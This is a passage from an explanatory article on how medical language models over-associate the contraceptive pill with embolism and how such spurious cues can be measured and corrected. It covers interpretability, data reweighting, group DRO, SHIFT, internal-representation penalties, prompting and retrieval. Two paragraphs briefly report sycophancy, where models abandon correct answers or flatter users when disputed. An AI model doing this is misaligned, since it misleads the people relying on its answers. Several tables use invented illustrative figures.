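In a case of diabetes, the original model reached the right diagnosis mainly by direct matching. In a case of HIV, it correctly linked fever, weight loss and thrush directly to HIV. But it also followed a chain from fever to flu, then to pneumococcal infection and finally to tuberculosis, although pneumococcal bacteria do not cause tuberculosis. The chain had more weight than the direct link, so the model gave the wrong answer.

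After further training, the model answered correctly, going from viruses and pathogens to opportunistic infections, then to immune deficiency and HIV. Tan and colleagues describe this as genuine causal understanding, which seems too strong. In a patient, HIV causes the immune deficiency, which allows the infections, so the model's steps run in the opposite order. That order makes sense for a diagnosis, but the lines in an attribution graph show what contributed to the model's answer, not cause and effect in the body.

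The further training also increased the share of features that the researchers classified as correct reasoning and reduced the share classified as wrong. They labelled these two groups by hand, using only 10 cases. A trained classifier identified two other groups, input-related and non-medical features, on 1,000 questions. The conclusions about reasoning therefore depend on a few hand-labelled graphs, and the paper describes no experiment that suppressed the features to confirm the routes.

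### Mapping medical knowledge by layer

A coarser approach is to look for the layers that handle a topic. Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo (2025), in *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models*, did this for five open models with four methods:

- projecting the activations onto a map to see which prompts cluster together;
- measuring how sensitive the output is to each layer's parameters;
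- removing one layer at a time and rating the damage to the answer;
- activation patching, which replaces one layer's output with its output for a different prompt.

In Llama 3.3 70B, the methods located most medical knowledge in the first half of the layers. Patients' ages appeared in layers 0 to 5, symptoms in 0 to 9 and 15 to 40, and drugs in 15 to 45. For diseases, the methods pointed to either layers 0 to 5 or 27 to 37. These ranges are wide and partly conflicting, so they can suggest where to look but do not show the path an association takes through the model.

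In most of the models, drugs clustered more by medical specialty than by how they work. Combined and progestogen-only pills belong to the same specialty, so a model that represents them similarly might more easily confuse their clot risks, though nobody seems to have tested this.

Activation patching fits the paired cases well. The tester runs the version without contraception, but replaces one layer's output with the output from the combined-pill version. With m for the embolism margin, the share of the pill's effect that this restores is:

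(m patched − m without pill) / (m with pill − m without pill)

In the earlier invented example, the margin was −5.3 without contraception and −1 with the pill in a model that overreacted to it. If patching one layer gave −2, that layer's output would be enough to restore 3.3 / 4.3, or about 77%, of the pill's effect. The result would not show whether the output represents the risk of clots or just the topic of contraception.

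### Two routes from the pill to embolism

Feature experiments could help make that distinction. A model might go directly from "pill" to "embolism", or from "pill" to the risk of clots and then to "embolism". Both routes can produce the same answer, and a model can use both at once, as Claude did when it linked Dallas to Austin.

Suppose a tester identifies features for clot risk and suppresses them in each version of the muscular case. The table gives invented margins of embolism over strain.

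| Version | Normal model | Clot-risk features suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| No contraception | −5.3 | −5.5 |
| Combined pill | −1.0 | −2.7 |
| Effect of the pill | 4.3 | 2.8 |

Suppressing the clot-risk features reduces the effect of the pill from 4.3 to 2.8. The remaining 2.8 appears to reach the answer without these features, but it may not all be spurious. The tester may have missed some clot-risk features, in which case part of the 2.8 still depends on clot risk. However the effect reaches the answer, the normal model's 4.3 is larger than the total of about 1.5 that the medical evidence supports.

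A direct route can also reflect sound knowledge. A doctor who has seen many such patients may think of embolism as soon as she hears "pill" and "breathless", without thinking through how oestrogen affects clotting proteins. A model may likewise have compressed many accurate statements about combined pills into one direct route. In Gemma's HIV case, the direct route was the correct one. A route through clot risk can still be wrong, for example if a progestogen-only pill activates the clot-risk features as strongly as a combined pill does.

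The tester can judge the direct route by repeating the experiment with the other contraceptives. If the effect that remains after suppression is about as large for the copper coil as for the combined pill, the route is a shortcut that responds to contraception as a topic. If the remaining effect is largest for combined pills, small for progestogen-only pills and absent for the coil, the route reflects real differences in risk, though it may give them too much weight.

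These conclusions require interventions because an attribution graph describes the replacement model, and the original model may produce the same answer in another way, through attention or through whatever the error terms cover. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat their graphs as hypotheses and regard a change in the original model's answer as the most important test. Agreement at earlier points in the model can be meaningless because their technique holds the activations before a chosen layer at set values, so the direct effects up to that layer match the graph automatically.

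The results of an intervention can also be misleading. Suppressing the embolism features would make "embolism" less likely regardless of what had activated them, so it would not show that the pill had. Very strong suppression may also disrupt the model more broadly. In another experiment, on questions about unfamiliar people, Lindsey and colleagues needed changes much larger than the features' normal activity, which suggested to them that they had found only part of the mechanism. A useful control is to suppress unrelated features by a similar amount and check that the pill's effect stays the same.

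All of these experiments require access to the model's activations, which companies rarely give to outsiders for their leading models. Open models such as Gemma have public transcoders, but each transcoder fits only the version of the model it was trained to imitate. When Tan and colleagues combined the original Gemma transcoders with their medically trained version of Gemma, the resulting replacement model almost never predicted the same next token as the medically trained model. Adapting the transcoders took 0.2 hours on one high-end processor, compared with about 210 hours to train new ones, so a tester with an open model could feasibly repeat the analysis after each round of training.

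## Weakening the association without losing the real warning

A good fix would stop a language model from attributing chest pain to the contraceptive pill when the pain has another clear cause, while keeping pulmonary embolism in its answers when the symptoms fit. The fix should also preserve the real differences between contraceptives. By the Danish figures, a combined pill should raise the log odds of embolism relative to muscle strain by about 1.5, a progestogen-only pill by about 0.6, and a copper coil not at all.

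Most published remedies have the simpler goal of making a cue irrelevant, so that, for example, a person's gender has no effect on a guess about their profession. Such a remedy, applied unchanged to the link between the pill and chest pain, would remove the medically sound part along with the excess. There seem to be no published tests of any remedy on this link, so the evidence comes from other cues.

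Developers can change the training text, the training procedure or the trained model's internals. Anyone who uses the model can change the prompt or give it clinical sources.

### Deleting and reweighting pages

The crudest remedy is to delete every page that mentions both the pill and chest pain. This would remove the official warnings, and probably many of the pages that explain how rare clots are. It would also teach a model the false link that chest pain hardly ever comes up in connection with the pill. In the toy corpus of 1,000 pages, about 45 pages would still mention the pill, and none of them would mention chest pain, compared with 3.6% of the pages that don't mention the pill.

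Removing repeated boilerplate is safer. In the same corpus, deleting the 50 copies of the leaflet considered earlier lowers the share of pill pages that mention chest pain from 62% back to 35%, and the warning remains in the original. This takes little extra work, because many developers already remove duplicates. But it doesn't close the gap between 35% and 3.6%, which exists because leaflets tend to mention both topics.

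Reweighting can close that gap. The developer divides each page type's share of the whole corpus by its share of the pages that mention the pill, and uses the result as a weight in training:

- Leaflets that mention the pill: 10% / 87% ≈ 0.115
- Other pages that mention the pill: 90% / 13% ≈ 6.9

With these weights, and matching ones for pages without the pill, chest pain appears on 5.8% of pages in each group. But nine pages now carry 90% of the total weight of pages about the pill, so any oddity in them has a large effect. The leaflets, which contain the warning, count about a ninth as much as before. The weights would also change what the model learns about every other topic on those pages.

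### Adding text

A developer can instead add missing text. Some of it could state frequencies, for example that combined pills are associated with about 8 extra clots per 10,000 women a year and that most chest pain in users has another cause. Experiments by Feng and colleagues suggest that enough such statements can change a model's causal answers. Experiments by Zhang, Li and Wu suggest that a model may repeat a plainly stated fact without being able to use it, so the added text should also apply the rates to varied cases.

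Counterfactual cases are another kind of added text. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) describes how to create them for tasks in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. The procedure finds the two-word phrases most strongly tied to one answer, then has a language model rewrite the first sentence of examples containing those phrases so that the correct answer changes. Each phrase then appears about equally often with conflicting answers, so it no longer predicts either.

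A developer could take a case of embolism in someone taking the pill and replace the swollen calf and breathlessness with a tender rib and a day of lifting furniture. The revised case still mentions the pill and chest pain, but the answer is now a muscle strain. Making the two answers equally common is right for a meaningless phrase, but it would go too far here because taking the pill is some evidence of a clot.

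### Which of two cues a model learns

Adding more cases does not help if the pill and the symptoms of embolism always appear together in them, since a model could get every answer right by using either cue. In experiments on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, researchers measured which cue dominates in this situation. They combined 37 features of text, such as its language, its formality and whether it contains code, into 663 pairs. They trained classifiers on passages in which the two features in a pair always appeared together, then tested them on passages in which the features conflicted.

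For example, one classifier learned to separate Spanish code from English prose. When it received Spanish prose and English code, it sorted them by language rather than by whether they contained code.

The experimenters found that they could give each feature a strength, s, much like a chess player's rating:

D(A, B) ≈ s(A) − s(B)

D is the average log odds with which a classifier follows feature A when A and B conflict. If D is 2, the classifier typically gives A's answer a probability of about 88%. Strengths fitted to all the other pairs of features predicted which feature the classifier would follow in 92.4% of cases when the experimenters retrained the whole model, and in 96.5% when they trained only a simple classifier on the model's activations.

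Language was among the strongest features, while lying and sycophancy were among the weakest. Describing the intended feature in the prompt usually moved the result towards that feature when the experimenters retrained the whole model, but barely affected the simple classifier.

A drug's name might be a stronger cue than a combination of symptoms spread across a case, but these experiments tested neither. Some related features broke the pattern. When confident passages were happy and hedged ones sad, the model learned mood, but when the pairing was reversed, it learned confidence. Language models wrote most of the passages and much of the code, and the write-up gives a more than 50% chance that at least one conclusion is wrong. The general pattern is more credible than the rank of any one feature. It implies that developers should include cases where the pill and the symptoms point to different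 diagnoses, and state in the training prompt that the symptoms matter.

### Balancing concepts

Deleting the word "pill" from the training cases would not be enough, because other words express the same idea. *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studied this with customer reviews. If most reviews that mention food are positive, a model may label a complaint about a "Thai steak" as positive, even if those words never appeared in its training examples. In a model trained on shoe reviews, words for the same concept, such as "small" and "sizing", had similar internal representations.

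The team used ChatGPT to mark which concepts each review contained. On restaurant reviews that people had already marked for one concept, service, it agreed with them 90.4% of the time. The researchers then measured how much a concept influenced the answer:

Bias@C = Δ₁ − Δ₀

Δ₁ is the model's accuracy on positive reviews that contain the concept, minus its accuracy on positive reviews that don't. Δ₀ is the same difference for negative reviews. A value above zero means the concept pushes the model towards "positive". For tasks with more than two labels, the researchers averaged the measure over all pairs of labels.

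Suppose a model recognises 95% of embolisms in pill users and 80% in other women, and correctly rules out embolism in 70% of pill users and 90% of other women. Δ₁ is then 15 points and Δ₀ is −20 points, so the bias is 35 points.

Zhou and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on the original reviews and on versions in which every review containing a given concept had the same sentiment. The table gives the bias in percentage points.

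| Concept | Sentiment kept | Original reviews | One-sided reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoes: size | Negative | 2.1 | −3.8 |
| Shoes: colour | Positive | 1.4 | 15.0 |
| Shoes: style | Positive | 11.6 | 13.7 |
| Films: acting | Positive | 3.7 | 8.7 |
| Films: comedy | Positive | 2.5 | 5.1 |
| Films: music | Positive | 12.1 | 8.3 |

In five of the six cases, the bias moved in the direction of the label imbalance. Music was the exception, so label balance is not the only influence. The researchers had ChatGPT write counterfactual reviews to even out the labels for each concept. They report that this reduced the bias without lowering accuracy and worked better than deleting words associated with the concept.

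Perfect balance would again remove the pill's real effect. A developer who wanted to keep it could choose the numbers to match the Danish ratio of 4.6. In an invented set of cases with the same ambiguous symptoms, the counts could be:

| Contraception | Embolism | Muscle strain | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 140 | 140 | 1 |
| Combined pill | 230 | 50 | 4.6 |

A model trained on this set could learn the correct ratio between users and non-users. But it would also learn that half of non-users with these symptoms have an embolism, which may be far too many. The developer would have to correct the overall rate separately, as epidemiologists do when they compare equal numbers of patients and healthy people.

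According to the survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), retraining is expensive for large models and can lead to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of abilities a model had before. The survey found relatively few studies of retraining, mostly on small models.

### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Another approach keeps the cases as they are and changes what training tries to minimise. Ordinary training minimises the average penalty over all N cases:

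min over θ of (1/N) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and ℓ for the penalty on a case xᵢ with the correct answer yᵢ. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, divides the cases into groups and minimises the average penalty of whichever group is doing worst:

min over θ of max over g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ), summing over the n_g cases in group g

The following invented example has four groups, formed by crossing the pill with the diagnosis.

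| Group | Cases | Penalty if the model relies on the pill | Penalty if it relies on symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pill, embolism | 450 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| No pill, strain | 450 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Pill, strain | 50 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| No pill, embolism | 50 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Average of all cases | 1,000 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Worst group | | 1.5 | 0.3 |

Ordinary training favours the model that relies on the pill, because its average penalty is lower, while group DRO favours the one that relies on symptoms.

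The method can fail if a network is large enough to memorise its training cases, because the penalty then approaches zero in every group and leaves the new objective little to reduce. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) found that group DRO did no better than ordinary training in such cases. With strong regularisation, which limits how closely a network can fit individual cases, group DRO improved accuracy in the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points on three tasks, and average accuracy stayed high.

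Group DRO also needs a group label for every case in the training and validation data, which *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) lists as a disadvantage compared with several other methods. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023) points out that the standard version puts each case in exactly one group and so cannot express uncertainty about the group. That would matter here because many texts mention "the pill" without specifying the type.

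The choice of groups can also make group DRO ignore a cue that is partly real. Consider pill users whose symptoms don't distinguish between embolism and strain. If the model gives embolism a probability of q, the penalty is −ln q in the embolism group and −ln(1 − q) in the strain group. Group DRO minimizes the larger penalty, so it would set q to 0.5. It would do the same for women with such symptoms who don't use the pill, ignoring both the pill and the rarity of embolism.

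Grouping cases by contraceptive and symptoms, but not by diagnosis, would avoid this. Each group would then contain both diagnoses, and its penalty would be lowest when the model's probability for each diagnosis matched that diagnosis's share of the group. This only works if those shares are realistic, which they are not in medical exam questions and case reports.

### Removing internal features with SHIFT

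All of these methods need cases in which the misleading cue and the correct answer disagree. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes SHIFT, a method that works without such cases but relies on a person to judge which of a model's internal features are relevant to the task.

They tested it on short professional biographies. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could get every answer right from gender alone. The test set contained equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. The researchers built the classifiers by training a simple final layer on top of two open models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. SHIFT then has four steps:

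1. **Find the features that matter.** Sparse autoencoders, which serve a similar purpose to the transcoders described earlier, split the model's activations into features. The effect of a feature is the change in the classifier's penalty when its activation a is set to zero. Running the model once for every feature would take too long, so the program estimates the effect as −a times the gradient of the penalty. With an activation of 2 and a gradient of −0.3, for example, removing the feature should raise the penalty by about 0.6.
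2. **Judge them.** A person reads the passages that activate each feature most and decides whether it is relevant to the profession.
3. **Remove the irrelevant ones.** The program sets their activations to zero.
4. **Retrain, if necessary.** The final layer trains again on the original, one-sided biographies.

The researchers judged 55 of 67 features in Pythia to be irrelevant, and 43 of 46 in Gemma. Many of these features promoted words associated with women in biographies of women. The table gives test-set accuracy in per cent. "Gender" is how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so 50 is ideal. "Worst" is the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

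| Method | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Random features removed | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
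| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

SHIFT with retraining did almost as well as training on balanced data. In Gemma, removing the features alone eliminated most of the gender effect but also made the classifier worse at identifying profession. Retraining reversed that loss without restoring the gender effect, even though gender still perfectly predicted profession in the biographies. The concept bottleneck is an older type of method that bases classification only on how closely a text matches a list of concepts. It did better than SHIFT without retraining in Gemma but worse in Pythia.

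Removing random features changed almost nothing, so the result depended on which features were removed. But choosing them may have been easier than usual, because the people who judged the features had also built the one-sided data and knew that gender was the misleading cue. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that different people may label features differently. Training sparse autoencoders also takes a lot of computation, and the method cannot interpret anything the autoencoders fail to capture.

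For the pill, a person could keep the features for clot risk and remove those for contraception as a general topic. It would be harder to decide what to do with a feature for combined pills, because it is medically relevant but may have too much influence. Setting it to zero would remove the real effect. Reducing its activation by a chosen fraction might be better, although SHIFT as published only removes features completely. The experiment also used binary classifiers, whereas a model that writes free text could mention the pill for many legitimate reasons.

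### Chest drains as a false sign of a collapsed lung

In an experiment with X-rays, researchers penalised a model's reliance on a cue during training instead of removing features afterwards. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube clearly visible on an X-ray. An image classifier can therefore learn to recognise the drain and miss patients who have not yet been treated.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier trained on 1,152 chest X-rays. Half showed both a collapsed lung and a drain, and half showed neither. The test set had 100 patients, 25 for each of the four combinations of lung condition and drain. Accuracy in the worst group was 33.3% after ordinary training and 56.0% when the same classifier was trained on balanced data.

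To reduce the reliance on drains, the researchers first found a direction v in the model's activations by subtracting the average activation without a drain from the average with one. They then added a term to the training penalty:

total penalty = ordinary penalty + λ × average of ν²

In the simplest version, ν is how fast the classifier's score changes as the activations move along v, and λ sets the strength of the correction. The model can still represent the drain, but training penalizes it if the drain affects the answer. With v taken from X-rays labelled for drains, the methods closed most of the gap to training on balanced data.

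The researchers also tried to find the cue without drain labels. They trained a sparse autoencoder, selected 120 features that separated the two training groups, and had Claude Opus 5.5 rate how spurious each one looked. The highest-rated features marked tubes, heart-monitor electrodes, text printed on the image and the image borders. The researchers used these features to sort X-rays into likely drain and no-drain groups, then calculated the directions from those groups. Several versions did as well as or better than training on balanced data.

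These results are promising for a perfectly misleading cue, but the test was small. With 25 patients in a group, one patient changes the group's accuracy by 4 points, although the published figures are averages over three runs. The researchers also chose their settings by worst-group accuracy on 100 labelled patients, so even the automatic version used some drain labels. An accuracy of 56% is poor for a question with two possible answers, so a classifier that matched it would still not be fit for clinical use.

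The same team tested the penalty on language models that tend to abandon a correct answer when a user disputes it. A judge model flagged signs of this tendency in less than 1% of the training data, and removing suspicious examples barely helped. One version of the penalty kept the tendency near its earlier level in a 7-billion-parameter model while preserving most of what the model gained from the training. That version also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters, but several others failed. Correcting the model internally can therefore work even when filtering the data does not. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) also reports removing spurious associations during later training without removing the underlying factors.

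For the pill, the penalty would need a target other than zero. Let ν be the change in the log odds of embolism versus strain when the combined pill is added to a case. A penalty on ν² pushes ν towards zero, whereas a penalty on (ν − 1.5)² would push it towards the medical estimate of 1.5. There seems to be no published test of this variant.

### Prompts and explicit reasoning

Changing the prompt takes almost no effort and is easy to reverse. It reduced errors in the tests by Nadkarni and Omar, but their prompt about common causes and their prompt about serious illnesses shifted the models' answers in opposite directions. In the drug-use study by Sakib and colleagues, no prompt removed most of the gap between patients who drank and those who didn't.

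A prompt can also increase the type of error it is meant to reduce. *Beacon* (2025) tested prompts against sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user. The user's emotional language accounted for 62.5% of Llama 3.1 8B's errors, so a new prompt discouraged the model from responding to it. Accuracy fell from 88.0% to 78.7%. Emotional language then accounted for 68.8% of errors, and a new type of error made up the rest. By these figures, errors due to emotional language rose from 7.5% to nearly 15% of all answers.

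For the pill, "do not assume that the pill is the cause" is therefore a risky instruction, since a model may respond by playing down embolism in every woman. A better prompt would ask the model to do three things:

- estimate how likely embolism would be from the symptoms alone;
- adjust that estimate for the type of contraceptive;
- state separately which diagnosis is most likely and which ones a doctor must rule out.

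This follows the structure of the earlier odds calculation. The model still needs a reasonable estimate from the symptoms, and anyone who uses such a prompt should test it on paired cases.

### Retrieving clinical sources

A program can also search a collection of medical documents and add the best matches to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. A model with the EMA's clot rates in its prompt has less need to rely on associations from its training. But the search can reproduce the original problem, because a query about the pill and chest pain will match the same leaflets that created the link.

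*Ruling Out to Rule In* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this from another field. An exam question describes a man with symptoms of Parkinson's disease who improves after taking an antiviral drug. The answer is amantadine, an antiviral that also treats Parkinson's. A search based only on the likely diagnosis returned reports that contained related terms but described medicines causing such symptoms instead of relieving them, and the model chose the wrong antiviral.

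Their remedy is to have a language model write two short hypotheses, one for the likely answer (H⁺) and one for the most plausible wrong answer (H⁻). The program then scores each document d by its similarity to both:

S(d) = Sim(d, H⁺) − λ × Sim(d, H⁻)

In the Parkinson's case, H⁻ described a viral brain infection. Subtracting it brought up documents about amantadine, and the model answered correctly. The table gives average accuracy on three sets of medical questions, with λ fixed at 1.

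| Model that answered | Ordinary search | Best of four other query methods | Contrastive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 38.2% | 50.9% | 55.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.0% | 53.2% | 61.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.9% | 63.8% | 68.1% |

The comparison did not include the models answering without any documents, so it does not show how much retrieval itself contributed.

The method failed when writers discussed the two hypotheses in nearly the same terms. Kim and colleagues call this semantic co-occurrence collapse, and it accounted for about 23% of the failures with a fixed λ. The program represents each hypothesis as a vector of length 1 and in effect searches with the difference between them. If the vectors have cosine similarity c, their difference has length √(2 − 2c). This length is 1.41 when the hypotheses are unrelated (c = 0) and 0.32 when c is 0.95, which leaves little to guide the search.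 In one case, about blood flow in the kidney, both hypotheses described the same mechanism, and the search returned general pages about the kidney.

The researchers then reduced λ as the similarity increased. In the simplest version, λ is 1 − c, so it would be 0.05 in the example above. The best adaptive version raised Llama's average from 55.0% to 59.8%. If two ideas are interchangeable in the documents, this method cannot help distinguish them, and the system just searches for the likely answer.

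For a woman on the pill with chest pain, both hypotheses might mention her contraceptive and her symptoms, so their vectors could be quite similar. More seriously, if the likely answer is a muscle strain and the plausible wrong answer is an embolism, the program will lower the ranking of the documents that contain the warning. If the model already overrates embolism, it may write embolism as the likely answer and search for documents that support it. A safer design would search separately for each diagnosis and always include current clinical guidance on when to suspect a clot.

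### An acceptance check

Before adopting any of these remedies, the developer should count false embolism calls and missed embolisms separately. In the invented test below, every woman takes a combined pill. A false call means the model ranks embolism first for a woman whose pain is clearly muscular. A miss means it does not recommend emergency assessment for a woman who has an embolism with typical symptoms.

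| Version | False calls in 400 muscular cases | Misses in 100 embolism cases | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fix | 60 (15%) | 4 (4%) | 64 |
| Fix A | 12 (3%) | 14 (14%) | 26 |
| Fix B | 24 (6%) | 4 (4%) | 28 |

Fix A misses more than three times as many embolisms as the original model, even though it makes the fewest errors overall and would therefore rank first on accuracy alone.

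The comparison between the fixes changes when the proportion of women with an embolism is realistic. In the earlier worked calculation, 30 of 1,020 pill users with a certain kind of chest pain had an embolism. If the test rates applied to those women, Fix A would make about 30 false calls and miss 4 embolisms, while Fix B would make about 59 false calls and miss 1. Most doctors would probably choose Fix B, since a false call may lead to an unnecessary scan but a missed embolism can be fatal.

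Paired results show whether the increase in misses could be due to chance. Suppose the model with Fix A misses 11 embolisms that the original model caught, and catches 1 that the original missed. McNemar's statistic is (11 − 1)² / 12 ≈ 8.3, above the threshold of 3.84. If Fix B changed no results, the true rate of new misses could still be as high as about 3%, because the original model caught only 96 embolisms in the test. A developer who wants to rule out a smaller increase needs more embolism cases, and should set the acceptable limit before seeing the results.

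The test should also include embolisms in women who don't take the pill. A model that recommends emergency care only when a case mentions contraception could pass the check above and still miss these embolisms.

### Checking for a substitute cue

A model that stops relying on one cue can start relying more on another, which *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) calls the Whac-a-Mole effect. To look for it, the tester can make several small changes to the muscular cases and measure how each one shifts the margin of embolism over strain. All the figures in this table are invented except the expected shifts, which for the drugs come from the Danish ratios and EMA's clot rates. Each shift is relative to the version with no contraception.

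| Change to the case | Expected shift | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Combined pill" | 1.5 | 4.3 | 1.6 |
| "Yasmin", a combined pill with drospirenone | 1.7 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| "Progestogen-only pill" | 0.6 | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| Copper coil | 0 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Copper coil and a recent visit to a contraception clinic | 0 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Rewording only | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The fix corrected the model's response to the phrases used in training, but the model still responds too strongly to a brand name. It also responds more strongly than before to mentions of the contraception clinic, which have become a substitute for the word "pill". A test that used only the phrase "combined pill" would have missed both problems.

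Substitution can also happen inside a model. Fel and colleagues trained an image model on pictures of birds in which the background perfectly predicted the type of bird, and penalised reliance on the direction that represented the background. When they kept that direction fixed, the model came to represent the background along a different one, which the penalty did not cover. Recalculating the direction during training largely solved this. Another method, LEACE, erased the background information that a linear detector could read from a middle layer. A new linear detector then scored 0.59 there, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but a more flexible detector still scored above 0.98. Two layers later, linear detectors could read the background again. After correcting the pill's internal representation, a developer should therefore train new detectors, since the old one may fail to find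 the information only because it has moved.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, points out that the usual tests do not establish whether a model that avoids known shortcuts now uses meaningful evidence, so the tester should also change the symptoms while keeping the contraceptive the same. Adding a swollen calf and sudden breathlessness should make embolism much more likely, and adding a tender rib should make it less likely. If neither change has much effect, the model has lost its shortcut without learning to use the symptoms.
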